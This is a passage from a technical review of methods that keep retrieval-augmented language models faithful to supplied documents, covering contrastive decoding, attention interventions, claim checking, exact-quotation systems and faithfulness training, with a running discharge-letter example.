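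Lee and colleagues saw this when they gave Llama 3.1 8B a passage listing American Olympic hockey victories in 1960 and 1980 and asked for the year of a win. The model answered "1960" with ordinary decoding but "not provided" with context-aware decoding. Across their six models, context-aware decoding got wrong 7.1% of the questions on unaltered passages that ordinary decoding got right. They also compared it with several variants, which differ mainly in what the second prompt contains. The table gives the change in average score relative to ordinary decoding.

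| Method | What the model's scores are compared with | False passages | Unaltered passages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Context-aware decoding | The question alone | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| AdaCAD | The question alone, with a strength that varies from token to token | +3.2 | +0.1 |
| Random-passage decoding | The same prompt with an unrelated passage | +5.8 | −0.3 |
| Instructive Decoding | The same prompt with the opposite instruction | +5.8 | 0.0 |
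| Factorized contrastive decoding | An unrelated passage and the opposite instruction, separately | +7.2 | +0.8 |

Lee and colleagues developed factorized contrastive decoding after noticing that removing the passage also changes the instruction, since "answer using the passage" no longer makes sense. When they changed one at a time, swapping the passage affected the model's predictions about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction. The instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted the model's memory, so they could amplify its effect without much harm elsewhere. Their method adds the full effect of the instruction and half the effect of the passage. It made 3.7% of right answers wrong on unaltered passages, about half as many as the original method.

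Better decoding helps less when the document lacks the answer. On FaithEval passages of this kind, factorized decoding raised the share of "unknown" replies, which the prompt requested, from 44.1% to 50.0%. If a letter contains no creatinine value, comparing scores cannot produce the right one and can only make the model more likely to abstain.

Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, address cases where a passage makes a model get wrong a question it would otherwise answer correctly, but their remedy suits a different goal from answering from supplied documents. At each token, their method compares the model's predictions with and without the passage. If the two are similar and the model is confident without the passage, the method ignores the passage. Otherwise, it uses the ordinary prediction with the passage if the model is confident in it, and a contrastive method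 if not. In one example, a passage about relations between the United States and China mentioned an announcement in 1978 but not the date the countries normalized relations. Ordinary decoding with the passage gave "1978," while the new method kept the correct answer from memory, January 1, 1979.

That answer is factual but not faithful, since the passage did not contain the date. A general assistant should probably give it, but a system designed to answer from the supplied documents should reply that the passage does not give the date. If the missing fact is a patient's creatinine, the model has no correct value in memory to use instead. The gate also gained little in Lee and colleagues' comparison, averaging about 0.2 points above ordinary decoding across false and unaltered passages.

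These methods slow generation and require model access that many builders lack. Context-aware decoding runs the model on two prompts for every token, which roughly doubles the computation. Factorized decoding runs it on three and took 3.1 times as long as ordinary generation. Both need the model's scores for all candidate tokens, which OpenAI's interface does not expose, so Tao and Agrawal could not run any of the decoding methods on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2. Some variants avoid the extra runs. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) raises the scores of tokens that occur in the source or are prominent there, and *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) uses the model's own attention and uncertainty to guide a single run. Both papers report better faithfulness with little overhead, but their methods still need an open model.

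### Adjusting the network while it writes

Other methods act on the parts of the network that produce the scores. A language model has many layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens, including those in the documents, to the place where the model is writing. A feed-forward network then adds information stored during training.

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of hallucination in the attention heads and feed-forward networks of Llama 2 7B, using answers from RAGTruth. For each attention head, they found the 10% of the document's tokens that received the most attention and measured how closely the model's representation of them matched that of the token being written. For each feed-forward network, they measured how much it changed the prediction of the next token. In 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads, the match with the document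 was closer on average in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones. The feed-forward networks in later layers changed the prediction more in hallucinated answers. Further tests indicated that the heads often attended to the right passage, but that the model lost the information before it wrote the answer.

They built a correction called AARF, short for Add Attention Reduce FFN, on these measurements. Before the model generates each token, AARF combines the measurements into a hallucination score. If the score is below a threshold, the model continues as normal. Above it, AARF multiplies the output of "copying heads," which tend to carry tokens over unchanged, by a number greater than 1, and the output of the suspect feed-forward networks by a number between 0 and 1. For the apixaban dose, this would strengthen the "5 mg" from the letter and weaken the usual doses the model learned in training.

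Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers written with and without AARF by three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. On 450 RAGTruth examples, the judge preferred the AARF answer in 155 to 170 cases, depending on the model, and the ordinary answer in 97 to 112, with the rest tied. The gain is real but modest, and win counts do not measure how many unsupported claims remain. AARF also depends on a detector that makes mistakes. The token-based detector classified whole answers correctly about 71% of the time for the 7B model and 77% for the 13B model.

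In *DeCoRe*, Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) combine this approach with contrastive decoding. They switch off the attention heads that retrieve information from the prompt, which should make the model hallucinate more, and then steer the normal model away from the altered model's predictions. Both versions receive the full prompt, so the comparison does not require removing the document.

All of these methods may look better in tests chosen by their inventors than in use. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven techniques on 11 models, using passages that were relevant, contradicted the model's memory, or had nothing to do with the question. The techniques included prompts, fine-tuning, two decoding methods and a method that suppresses selected attention heads. Most had trouble with at least one kind of passage, and many did better on simple artificial data than on realistic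 text. The attention-head method needed a lot of preparation but added little time to each answer, while the decoding methods needed less preparation but more time per answer. When the passage is irrelevant, CUB's scoring rewards repeating the answer from memory, so a high score there does not show that a technique helps a model say that the passage lacks the answer.

### Checking and correcting the finished answer

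Checking an answer after it is generated works with any model, because the check needs only the documents and the answer. The system checks each claim against the documents, as an evaluator would, then deletes or rewrites the claims that fail.

Suppose a set of answers contains 100 claims, of which 6 are unsupported. A checker catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones. If the system deletes everything the checker flags, it removes about 5 unsupported claims and about 5 supported ones, leaving about 90 claims, of which about 1 is unsupported.

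| | Before | Deleted | Left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supported claims | 94 | 4.7 | 89.3 |
| Unsupported claims | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Share unsupported | 6% | | 1.3% |

One pass removes four-fifths of the unsupported claims, but it also removes nearly five sound claims. If an answer contains ten claims and errors are independent, the chance of at least one unsupported claim would fall from 46% to about 11%.

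The outcome depends on the checker and on how many claims were unsupported to begin with. Two of the models in GauntletScore caught about 67% of unsupported claims on a public benchmark and wrongly flagged about 11% of supported ones. At those rates, the same pass would leave 2.3% of claims unsupported and delete ten sound claims to remove four unsupported ones. If only 1 claim in 100 is unsupported, the better checker in the table removes an average of 0.8 unsupported claims and about five sound ones per 100. As the model becomes more faithful, a larger share of the deleted claims are sound, so a builder who switches to a better model should reconsider whether automatic deletion is still worthwhile.

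Running the same checker again achieves little, because it will probably miss the same claims. A second, equally accurate checker that made independent mistakes would reduce the rate to about 0.3%, but it would also reject four or five more sound claims. Real checkers often make mistakes on the same difficult claims, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

Deletion can also change the meaning of what is left. If the checker wrongly flags "Aspirin has been stopped," the remaining answer lists apixaban but doesn't mention aspirin, so the doctor may assume the patient still takes both. Deleting the invented creatinine value leaves half of the doctor's question unanswered, with no explanation.

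Rewriting avoids some of this. A model that receives the flagged claim and the letter can cut "for atrial fibrillation" and keep the dose, or replace the creatinine value with "There is no kidney result in the letter." The rewritten sentence may contain a new mistake, so it needs checking too. *CUB* tested a related technique, in which separate runs of a model judged whether the passage was relevant and whether the answer followed it, and the model then corrected itself. Hagström and colleagues rated the technique as needing a lot of computation per answer, although it needed no preparation. A small checker such as MiniCheck needs much less computation than a large model, but with either one the reader can't see a sentence until the system has checked it.

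A builder can keep all the content by marking flagged claims instead of deleting them. The doctor would then see the creatinine value with a warning that the checker found no support for it. The worked example would produce 9.5 warnings per 100 claims, half of them false alarms, which a reader with the letter at hand can check. Marking is less suitable for someone who will act on the answer without opening the documents.

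### When the documents are wrong

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a strict grounding prompt increases the danger from false documents. They took questions that a model answered correctly without documents, supplied evidence with one statement edited to support a wrong answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer. The strict prompt required the model to treat the documents as the primary source even if they seemed mistaken, while a permissive prompt let it override them with its own knowledge.

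Across 15 systems and three sets of general-knowledge questions, the strict prompt raised the rate of switching by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. On English medical exam questions, GPT-5.6 adopted the false answer 21.4% of the time with the strict prompt and 9.8% with the permissive one. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 18.7% and 8.2%. On one of the general-knowledge sets, GPT-5.6's rates were about 20% and 8%. With unedited documents, the strict prompt made almost no difference to average accuracy on that set. Models switched more often when the false statement was near the end of the text.

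Even with the strict prompt, GPT-5.6 resisted the false answer far more often than the models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. This is probably because Zhou and colleagues changed only one statement, so the rest of the evidence could show that it was false. Jeripity Venkata gave the same explanation for the older disagreements.

These results do not show that the permissive prompt is better in general, because they come from questions whose answers the model already knew. The model cannot already know a particular patient's dose or the terms of a private contract, so a strict prompt gives up very little on such questions. A strict prompt is riskier when the documents make general claims, such as which treatment works, because the model's own knowledge could have exposed an error. A system that handles both kinds of question could ask the model what the document recommends and, in a separate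 step with a permissive prompt, whether the recommendation is sound.

Context-aware decoding carries the same risk. Its gains on NQ-Swap and FaithEval consist of answers that follow false passages, and Lee and colleagues advise checking text from outside sources before using their method. Automatic deletion can increase the risk. Asked about the altered discharge summary that recommended cold milk, a good model might repeat the advice and add that milk does not treat bleeding. A checker that compares the answer only with the summary would flag the warning, and the system would delete it but keep the advice. The system should therefore separate comments about a document's reliability from claims about its contents, and exempt those comments from deletion.

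## Answering with exact quotations

An ordinary program can determine whether a document contains a given string of words, whereas a checker can only estimate whether a passage supports a claim. A system can therefore make its answers easier to verify by attaching an exact quotation to each claim, or by answering only with quotations. A doctor, for example, would then read the words of the discharge letter instead of a model's account of them. However, the program confirms only that the quoted words are in the document, and the model may still have chosen the wrong ones.

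The weakest way to get an exact quotation is to ask the model for one and compare it with the document afterwards. Constrained decoding is stricter because, as the model writes, it blocks any token that would depart from the source. The most reliable way is to have the model return only a location, such as a sentence number, and have ordinary code copy the words from there.

### Testing a quotation against the document

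Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work*, used a program to check a model's quotations from medical abstracts. The program replaced every run of spaces and line breaks with a single space and removed any quotation marks around the model's quotation. It then accepted the quotation only if the abstract contained it as one unbroken string.

That rule works for clean text. For text taken from PDFs or word processors, the program also has to handle curly and straight quotation marks, different kinds of dash, joined letters such as "fi" stored as one character, and words hyphenated across two lines. It should standardize these in the same way in the document and the quotation. It should also record where each character came from, so that it can show the reader the original text.

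Removing too much from the text before comparing it is dangerous. If the program deletes punctuation, "2.5 mg" becomes "25 mg," and an invented dose of 25 mg matches a letter that lists 2.5 mg. Plain string matching can also accept a wrong dose. If the letter says "2.5 mg twice daily," the quotation "5 mg twice daily" passes because those characters follow the decimal point. Searching for whole words may not help, since many search tools treat the decimal point as a word boundary. The program has to check that a quotation doesn't start or end inside a number.

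A short quotation can match several places in a document. In a letter that lists six drugs, "twice daily" may appear beside four of them, so the program should require enough words to match only one place. If the model shortens a quotation with an ellipsis, the program can match each part separately, in order, and leave the gap visible.

Scanned pages add another source of error because optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns an image of a page into text, can misread characters. If it reads "5 mg" as "S mg," a model may correct the error and quote "5 mg," which matches the page but fails the check against the OCR text. It is worse if OCR misreads the dose as "6 mg," because the wrong quotation then passes the check. For scanned records, the system should therefore show the image of the quoted line as well as the text.

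### Repairing or rejecting a failed quotation

A failed quotation is often nearly right. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, noticed this while developing FullCite, a method in which the model follows each claim with a document identifier and a verbatim passage. In one version, when the passage doesn't match, the program looks for the most similar passage in the named document and uses the document's words instead. It measures similarity as

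similarity = number of distinct words in both passages / number of distinct words in either passage

and makes the replacement if the result is high enough. Yeginbergen and colleagues got the best results with a threshold of 0.7.

Suppose the model quotes the letter as "Apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily. Aspirin stopped." when the dose in the letter is 5 mg. The two passages share six of eight distinct words, so the similarity is 0.75 and the program corrects the dose in the quotation. But the model's claim may still give the dose as 2.5 mg, which the repaired quotation contradicts, so the system has to check the claim again after every repair. A cautious builder would also refuse to repair any quotation in which a number, a unit or a word such as "not" differs.

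If no passage is similar enough, the system can search the other documents, in case the model named the wrong one, and then ask the model to try again. FullCite allows up to three retries, each with more randomness in word choice. If they all fail, it replies that it cannot answer from the documents. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions, the retries failed around 40% of the time.

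Yeginbergen and colleagues suggest that some of the ASQA documents contained no explicit evidence. However, a model that fails to produce the required format triggers the same reply, and the two cases need different messages. Telling the doctor "the system found no matching quotation" gives them a reason to open the letter, while telling them "the letter does not give the dose" would be false.

### Allowing only words from the source

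A second version of FullCite prevents false quotations while the model is writing. It uses a finite-state automaton, a program that tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document identifier or a quotation. The model can write claims freely, but within a quotation the program sets the probability of a token to zero unless it continues a passage in the document. If the model has quoted "Aspirin" from the discharge letter, it can write "stopped" next but not "continued."

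The constraint guarantees that the quoted words appear in the source, but it also forces the model to quote something. Suppose the model has already claimed that the last creatinine was 88. It can't invent a sentence to support this, so it will probably quote the nearest thing available, "Check kidney function in two weeks." This quotation passes string matching even though it doesn't support the claim, whereas an unconstrained model might have written a false quotation that string matching would catch. A builder can reduce this risk by allowing the model to state that it found no supporting passage.

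Yeginbergen and colleagues tested FullCite with two small open-weight models on three datasets. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and ExpertQA covers 32 fields. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well the quotations agreed with the evidence that annotators or a larger model had marked.

| Dataset and model | Prompt only | Constrained decoding | Repair by similarity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
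| ASQA, Qwen3 8B | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| ASQA, Gemma 3 12B | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| BioASQ, Qwen3 8B | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| BioASQ, Gemma 3 12B | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| ExpertQA, Qwen3 8B | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| ExpertQA, Gemma 3 12B | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Repair did at least as well as the constraint in every row. This may be because a constrained model's first few words determine which passage it quotes, while repair can use the model's whole output to find the intended passage. Gemma did best on BioASQ without either method, so enforcing exact words does not always improve the choice of evidence. The models also favoured earlier documents. Each BioASQ question comes with five documents, but 81.8% of the citations pointed to the first two. Larger models may do better on all of these measures.

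*Guidance* (2026) describes a different way to intervene during writing. The method first breaks the documents into pairs, each holding the beginning and ending of a fact. For the discharge letter, one pair might be "Apixaban" and "5 mg twice daily." As the model writes, the method looks ahead at the model's next words. If they match the beginning of a stored fact, the method inserts the stored ending and a citation in place of the model's own words. It needs no training, and on LongBench-Cite, a test of citations in answers about long documents, it improved the citation F1 score by 11.2% over the best earlier methods. Matching is probably its weak point, because if one letter lists 2.5 mg and a later one 5 mg, "Apixaban" has two genuine endings.

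Like the decoding methods for faithfulness, constrained decoding and *Guidance* need access to the decoding process, which is rarely available with closed models. Developers using a closed model can still ask it to state where each quotation appears in the document.

### Letting ordinary code insert the words

A program can quote by location by numbering the sentences of the discharge letter from 1 to 3 and showing the numbered text to the model. When asked for the dose, the model returns "1," and the program prints "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily." The model never writes the quotation, so it cannot drop a decimal point. If it returns "4," the program rejects the answer because the letter has no fourth sentence.

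VerbatimRAG, an open-source system, builds answers from source text. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovacs, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes an early version that answered questions about patient records. An extractor picked out relevant sentences, a language model wrote a template for the answer, and the program inserted the sentences into it word for word. The system scored 42.01% in a research competition, ahead of the organisers' baseline, a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters.

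The model still writes freely only in the template, so it can still hallucinate there. If it writes "The last kidney result was:" before an exact sentence from the letter, the answer is misleading when that sentence contains no result. A fixed introduction such as "These passages may be relevant:" is duller but safer, because it doesn't claim that the passages contain the answer.

Anthropic offers quotation by location as a feature of its models. According to *Citations*, the system splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, and Claude marks the sentences that support each claim. The software then looks up those sentences and adds their text to the response. The developer doesn't pay for the quoted words as output, though the feature makes the input slightly longer. In an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic guaranteed that every citation would point to a valid place in the supplied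 documents. In its own tests, Anthropic found that the feature gave better citations than asking for them in a prompt.

Even with this guarantee, some claims may have no citation. Anthropic tells developers who extract several facts at once to check that each has both a value and a citation, and warns that a prompt asking only for structured data may produce few citations or none. Scanned PDFs without extractable text cannot be cited. A developer could run OCR on them first, but the guarantee would then cover only the OCR text, not the scanned page.

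OpenAI similarly advises developers who build their own citations to give each passage a stable identifier, have the model return only that identifier, and use their own code to find the text. It recommends using paragraphs or other blocks for most systems, because exact line numbers are harder for models to produce. Larger blocks make it harder for the reader to find the relevant sentence.

Other citation features identify a source without picking out its exact words. OpenAI's file search tool returns a file name and a position. An OpenAI engineer, replying to axelrothing in *How to handle file citations with the new Responses API?*, confirmed that this position is where the citation should go in the answer. A developer who took it for a place in the source would highlight the wrong text. In Google's *GroundingMetadata*, start and end positions also mark a stretch of the answer, which the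 system links to one or more retrieved passages. Cohere's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)* likewise marks words in the answer and attaches the supporting document to them. Google's separate File Search tool may also give a page number. A builder who wants exact quotations from these tools has to add a step that selects the words and checks them.

### How often an exact quotation supports the answer

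Windisch and colleagues gave three models the titles and abstracts of 200 randomised cancer trials and asked whether each trial admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease (cancer that has spread), both or neither. The models could also answer "unclear." In one condition they gave only this label, and in the other they also had to quote the abstract. Each model labelled every trial three times per condition, for 600 runs per model in each condition.

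The table reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four categories, calculated only on runs where the model gave a definite label. Ranges cover the verdicts of three judges.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coverage, label only → with quotation | 86.2% → 84.3% | 98.3% → 92.8% | 96.0% → 94.5% |
| Runs with a quotation that matched | 83.3% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
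| Predictions whose quotation the judges accepted | 73.8–78.8% | 48.0–59.0% | 67.2–73.5% |
| Macro-F1, label only → with quotation | 0.910 → 0.916 | 0.933 → 0.945 | 0.828 → 0.777 |
| Macro-F1, matching quotations only | 0.917 | 0.946 | 0.774 |
| Macro-F1, accepted quotations only | 0.924–0.947 | 0.932–0.951 | 0.856–0.917 |

The models copied very accurately, with 96.5% to 98.8% of the quotations they returned matching the abstract. The share of runs with a matching quotation was lower, at 83.3% to 91.2%, mainly because the models didn't need to quote anything when they answered "unclear".

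The models were less good at choosing what to copy. Windisch and colleagues showed each label and its quotation, without the abstract, to all three models and asked whether the quotation supported the label. The models accepted between 48.0% and 78.8% of predictions, depending on which model had answered and which was judging, and rejected some of their own quotations.

Windisch and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the predictions that came with evidence. However, all nine percentages correspond to whole numbers of runs only if the total is 600, so they probably count abstentions as failures. If so, the judges accepted 88% to 93% of the quotations from GPT-5.2, 71% to 78% of those from Claude and 51% to 63% of those from Gemini. These rates are higher than the published range, but many of Gemini's exact quotations still did not support its labels.

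A label can be correct even when its quotation is rejected, partly because the judges make mistakes. The model also had to supply one unbroken quotation, but an abstract may mention localised and metastatic disease in different sentences, so a correct answer of "both" could be impossible to support. Some abstracts omit the information. The two human annotators first disagreed on nine trials, and reading the full papers changed seven of those labels from "metastatic" to "both".

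Checking that quotations matched the document exactly barely helped separate right labels from wrong ones. When Windisch and colleagues kept only the answers with matching quotations, macro-F1 changed by at most 0.003. Keeping only the answers that a judge accepted raised macro-F1 from 0.777 to at least 0.856 for Claude and by less for GPT-5.2. It made little difference for Gemini, whose labels were already the most accurate. An exact-match check alone will catch invented quotations but is unlikely to make answers more accurate.

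The requirement also had drawbacks. Coverage fell by 1.5 to 5.5 percentage points, partly because all three models answered "unclear" more often. Gemini's coverage fell the most because its invalid outputs rose from 1.5% to 5.0%. When Windisch and colleagues took the majority answer from each model's three runs, Claude's accuracy dropped from 78.5% to 72.5%, while the changes for the other two models could be due to chance. The quotations varied more between runs than the labels did. Gemini's quotations shared only 66% of their distinct words across runs, compared with about 90% for the other two models, so two people who ask the same question may see different passages.

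### Finding the right words

Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, directly measured the choice of words to quote. They applied VerbatimRAG to more than 114,000 research papers on language technology and wrote short search queries with the help of a language model. For 20 of these queries, researchers in the field read the five passages that the search step ranked highest and marked the words in each that best answered the query. They found something relevant in 47 of the 100 passages.

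| Extractor | Precision | Recall | Word-level F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small model trained for the task | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5, the best large model | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Mistral Small, prompted to select more text | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |

Precision and recall are calculated as for span detectors, but over words instead of characters. Even the best extractor missed more than half of the words the researchers had marked, and about a third of the words it showed were unmarked. It invented none of the words, so the paper's description of its system as "hallucination-free" is fair in that narrow sense.

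The small model has only 150 million parameters. It learned from about 21,000 examples labelled by Qwen 3.6 35B and beat that model's score of 46.7. Its main advantage was that it often returned nothing. It did this for 60 passages, which means it missed at least 7 of the 47 relevant ones. Mistral returned nothing for only 35, so it must have extracted text from at least 18 passages that contained nothing relevant.

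One query was about how many training examples were left after downsampling (discarding part of a dataset) in work on hate speech detection. A retrieved passage described a hate speech dataset in detail but did not mention downsampling. The small model correctly returned nothing. Four other extractors returned genuine sentences and tables about labels and dataset sizes, any of which a hurried reader could mistake for the answer.

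The scores depend on a small test and on difficult judgements. Recski and colleagues reduced one passage of 4,700 characters to a single sentence of 92 characters, but kept 76% of another passage for the same query. They could not properly measure how well annotators agreed, so an extractor may lose points for a choice that another expert would have accepted. Extraction should be easier when the source is a short discharge letter and the question is specific. A builder can also choose whether the extractor should lean towards including too much or leaving something out. A doctor reading three sentences can ignore an extra one, so high recall matters more there than in a search through thousands of pages.

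### How exact words can mislead

The examples below all use the discharge letter, and every quotation in them would pass a string match.

| Answer | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Current medicines: 'Apixaban 5 mg twice daily', 'Aspirin'." | The quotation leaves out "stopped," which reverses the meaning. |
| "The patient now takes 'Apixaban 5 mg twice daily'." | A later letter may have changed the dose. |
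| "Latest kidney result: 'Check kidney function in two weeks'." | The sentence is real but contains no result. |

The aspirin example drops a negation, even though the letter never uses the word "not." Quoting "restart aspirin" from "Do not restart aspirin" would be just as exact and dangerous. Extending every quotation to the full sentence can prevent most of these errors. Anthropic's feature already does this in plain text, where a sentence is the smallest unit it can cite.

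Even a full sentence can lack context. The line about apixaban might appear under a heading such as "Medicines before admission" or in a two-year-old letter. The reader needs to see the heading, the date and the sentences on either side. Recski and colleagues attach section titles to each passage to improve the search, and a builder could show the same titles next to the quotation.

Detecting a quotation that doesn't answer the question requires judging its meaning, so the system again needs a checker. The checker's task is easier than before because it compares one claim with one or two sentences instead of every document. It should receive only the claim, the question and the quotation with its context. If it had all the documents, it might find support elsewhere and approve a quotation that doesn't support the claim.

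A system can also combine string tests with model judgements. *An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment* describes one in which a program checks for invalid document numbers and for gene identifiers that are missing from the evidence, while a language model judges whether the evidence supports each statement. A statement loses its "supported" label if either check fails, and the whole answer fails if at least 30% of its statements are unsupported. That limit would be far too high for a list of drug doses.

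### When a quotation is enough

Quotation works best when the answer already exists as a sentence in the documents and the reader can interpret it. Examples include the dose of apixaban, the notice period in a contract and the wording of an exclusion in an insurance policy. In law, the reader may need the exact wording, and a paraphrase could change its effect. If the system shows the full sentence in context, the model doesn't have to add anything.

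For many questions, no sentence in the document states the answer. "Has kidney function worsened since discharge?" needs two results and a comparison. "When is the next blood test due?" needs the date of the letter and some arithmetic. "Can the patient take ibuprofen?" needs medical knowledge that the letter doesn't contain. Even a plain yes-or-no question requires the model to draw a conclusion, and Yeginbergen and colleagues found that models cited evidence least often on those questions. Developers can train models to copy more, as in Quote-Tuning and CopyPasteLLM, but copying doesn't supply a missing comparison. A model rewarded for copying may also copy text that doesn't help.

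For these questions, the system can quote the facts and keep its conclusion separate. Suppose a hospital report gives a creatinine of 88 µmol/L and a later report gives 130. The system would show both sentences with their dates, use ordinary code to calculate the 48% rise, and then write, "This suggests that kidney function has worsened." The reader can quickly verify the numbers and concentrate on the inference. A checker should still examine the inference, since it can be wrong even when the quotations are exact.

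A quotation cannot prove that something is missing from a document. "There is no kidney result in the letter" is a correct and useful answer, but the letter contains no sentence that the system could quote to prove it. The system can show the closest passage, "Check kidney function in two weeks," but it must make clear that this is an instruction, not a result. The doctor can confirm the gap by reading all three sentences of the letter, but would have to trust the search if the file had 300 pages.

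## Training models to rely on the supplied text

Prompts, decoding methods and output checks have to correct the model every time it answers. Training changes the model's weights so that it relies on the documents over its parametric knowledge by default. This requires no extra computation per answer, but the developer needs a model they can retrain and an automatic way to tell faithful answers from unfaithful ones.

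### From human ratings to automatic scores

An early example is GopherCite, the model in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). It wrote each answer with a supporting quotation, and a special syntax limited the quotation to exact words from the retrieved documents. Human raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) places GopherCite among the first systems to use reinforcement learning to encourage citation. Later researchers replaced the raters with scores that a program could calculate.

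Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, found one for quotation. Their method, Quote-Tuning, uses a fast lookup tool to check whether strings of 25 characters occur in Wikipedia. An answer's score is

quoting score = 25-character strings found in Wikipedia / all 25-character strings in the answer

A quotation must be at least 25 characters long to earn any reward, and "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily" is exactly 25. The model writes several answers to each question, and a program pairs a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length. DPO then trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Matching the lengths keeps the model from simply learning to write longer answers.

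Training on questions drawn from a set of 20,000 raised Llama 2 7B's average score from 34.9% to 54.5%. Choosing the best of 32 answers from the model without this training gave 50.4%, but took much more computation per answer. Automatic measures of answer quality stayed about the same or improved slightly.

However, Quote-Tuning supplies no documents. It trains the model to quote Wikipedia from memory, which teaches it to use its parametric knowledge more carefully but doesn't help it answer from a document it hasn't memorized, such as a patient's discharge letter. Later methods also ranked answers automatically and trained with DPO, but they compared the answers with the supplied text.

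### Preferring the passage to memory

*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trains models on passages that contradict facts they have probably memorised. The facts concern subjects from the most visited Wikipedia pages. GPT-4 wrote a passage containing each fact, and a program replaced the true answer with a false one, for example by making the English footballer Bobby Moore American. Training then favours answers reasoned from the altered passage over answers reasoned from the real facts.

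The resulting dataset, ConFiQA, also serves as a test. On its simplest questions, training on both faithful and rejected answers raised the share of answers that followed the false passage from 35.8% to 69.7% for Llama 3 8B and from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2 7B. Supervised fine-tuning on the faithful answers alone raised it only to 36.9% and 24.8%, so the models seem to have learned mainly from the contrast with the rejected answers.

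RHIO, a 2025 method, applies the same idea to longer answers. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, by Si, Zhao and colleagues, describes how the developers generate unfaithful answers and train the model to tell them from faithful ones.

### Training a model to copy

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, noticed that the models in RAGTruth that copied more from their documents tended to hallucinate less. This was a correlation across only six models, but it suggested a training target. They measured copying in two ways:

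copy share = words in copied fragments / words in the answer

copy density = sum of the squared lengths of the copied fragments / words in the answer

They call the first measure copy coverage. Squaring the lengths gives more weight to long fragments, as the first two answers below show.

| Answer about the discharge letter | Lengths of copied fragments | Copy share | Copy density |
|---|---|---:|---:|
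| "The patient takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily." | 5 | 62.5% | 3.1 |
| "Twice daily the patient takes 5 mg apixaban." | 2, 2, 1 | 62.5% | 1.1 |
| "Aspirin 5 mg twice daily." | 1, 4 | 100% | 3.4 |

The third answer scores highest but is false, because it joins two genuine fragments that don't belong together. Long and colleagues therefore combined copying with other tests when building the training data for their model, CopyPasteLLM.

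They first generated six answers to each question. Three came from ordinary prompts, including one that told the model to rely strictly on the context and one that asked for citations. The other three came from prompts designed to produce copied text:

- CP-Order selects the relevant sentences and arranges them, adding nothing. For the discharge letter, it might return "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Check kidney function in two weeks."
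- CP-Link does the same but adds linking sentences of up to 15 words.
- CP-Refine has one model write an answer and another review its copying, faithfulness, relevance and fluency. The writer then revises the answer, for up to five rounds.

These prompts can help even without training. With DeepSeek-V3, the average faithfulness score from two checkers was 71.9 for the prompt telling the model to rely on the context, 91.0 for CP-Order and 88.9 for CP-Refine. CP-Refine produced more fluent answers than CP-Order. The checkers may be biased toward copied text, though, so part of the gain could come from how faithfulness was measured.

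Answers then had to pass thresholds for faithfulness (measured with AlignScore and MiniCheck), copying, relevance and fluency. A judge model compared the remaining answers in pairs, checking for altered details and for conclusions that joined unrelated facts. Each answer received an Elo rating based on these comparisons, and the highest-rated one became the chosen answer.

When the correct final answer was known, Long and colleagues "stamped" it onto the end of the chosen response. They stamped wrong answers onto the other copied responses and used these as rejected examples alongside the ordinary ones. This produced about five pairs per question for DPO.

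CopyPasteLLM used only 365 training questions, compared with 18,000 for Context-DPO. The difference in effort is smaller than the difference in question counts, because each question produced several training pairs and DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, wrote the responses. The trained models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so they were also learning from a much larger model.

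| Accuracy with Llama 3 8B on false passages | Context-DPO | CopyPasteLLM |
|---|---:|---:|
| FaithEval | 80.2% | 92.8% |
| ConFiQA, one fact | 88.9% | 83.6% |
| ConFiQA, linked facts with one false | 88.4% | 80.9% |
| ConFiQA, linked facts, all false | 92.1% | 86.8% |

Each method performed best on the dataset that supplied its training examples. CopyPasteLLM trained on 365 questions, 241 of them from FaithEval, and Long and colleagues tested it on the other 759 FaithEval questions. Context-DPO trained on ConFiQA. CopyPasteLLM was not trained on ConFiQA, so its results there are better evidence that the training generalises than its 92.8% on FaithEval.

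The size of its lead is also uncertain. Si and colleagues tested Context-DPO on FaithEval with the same base model and measured 37.5%, compared with 52.0% for the untrained model. To score answers, Long and colleagues asked for a single letter, while Si and colleagues searched the response for keywords. The training runs may also have differed.

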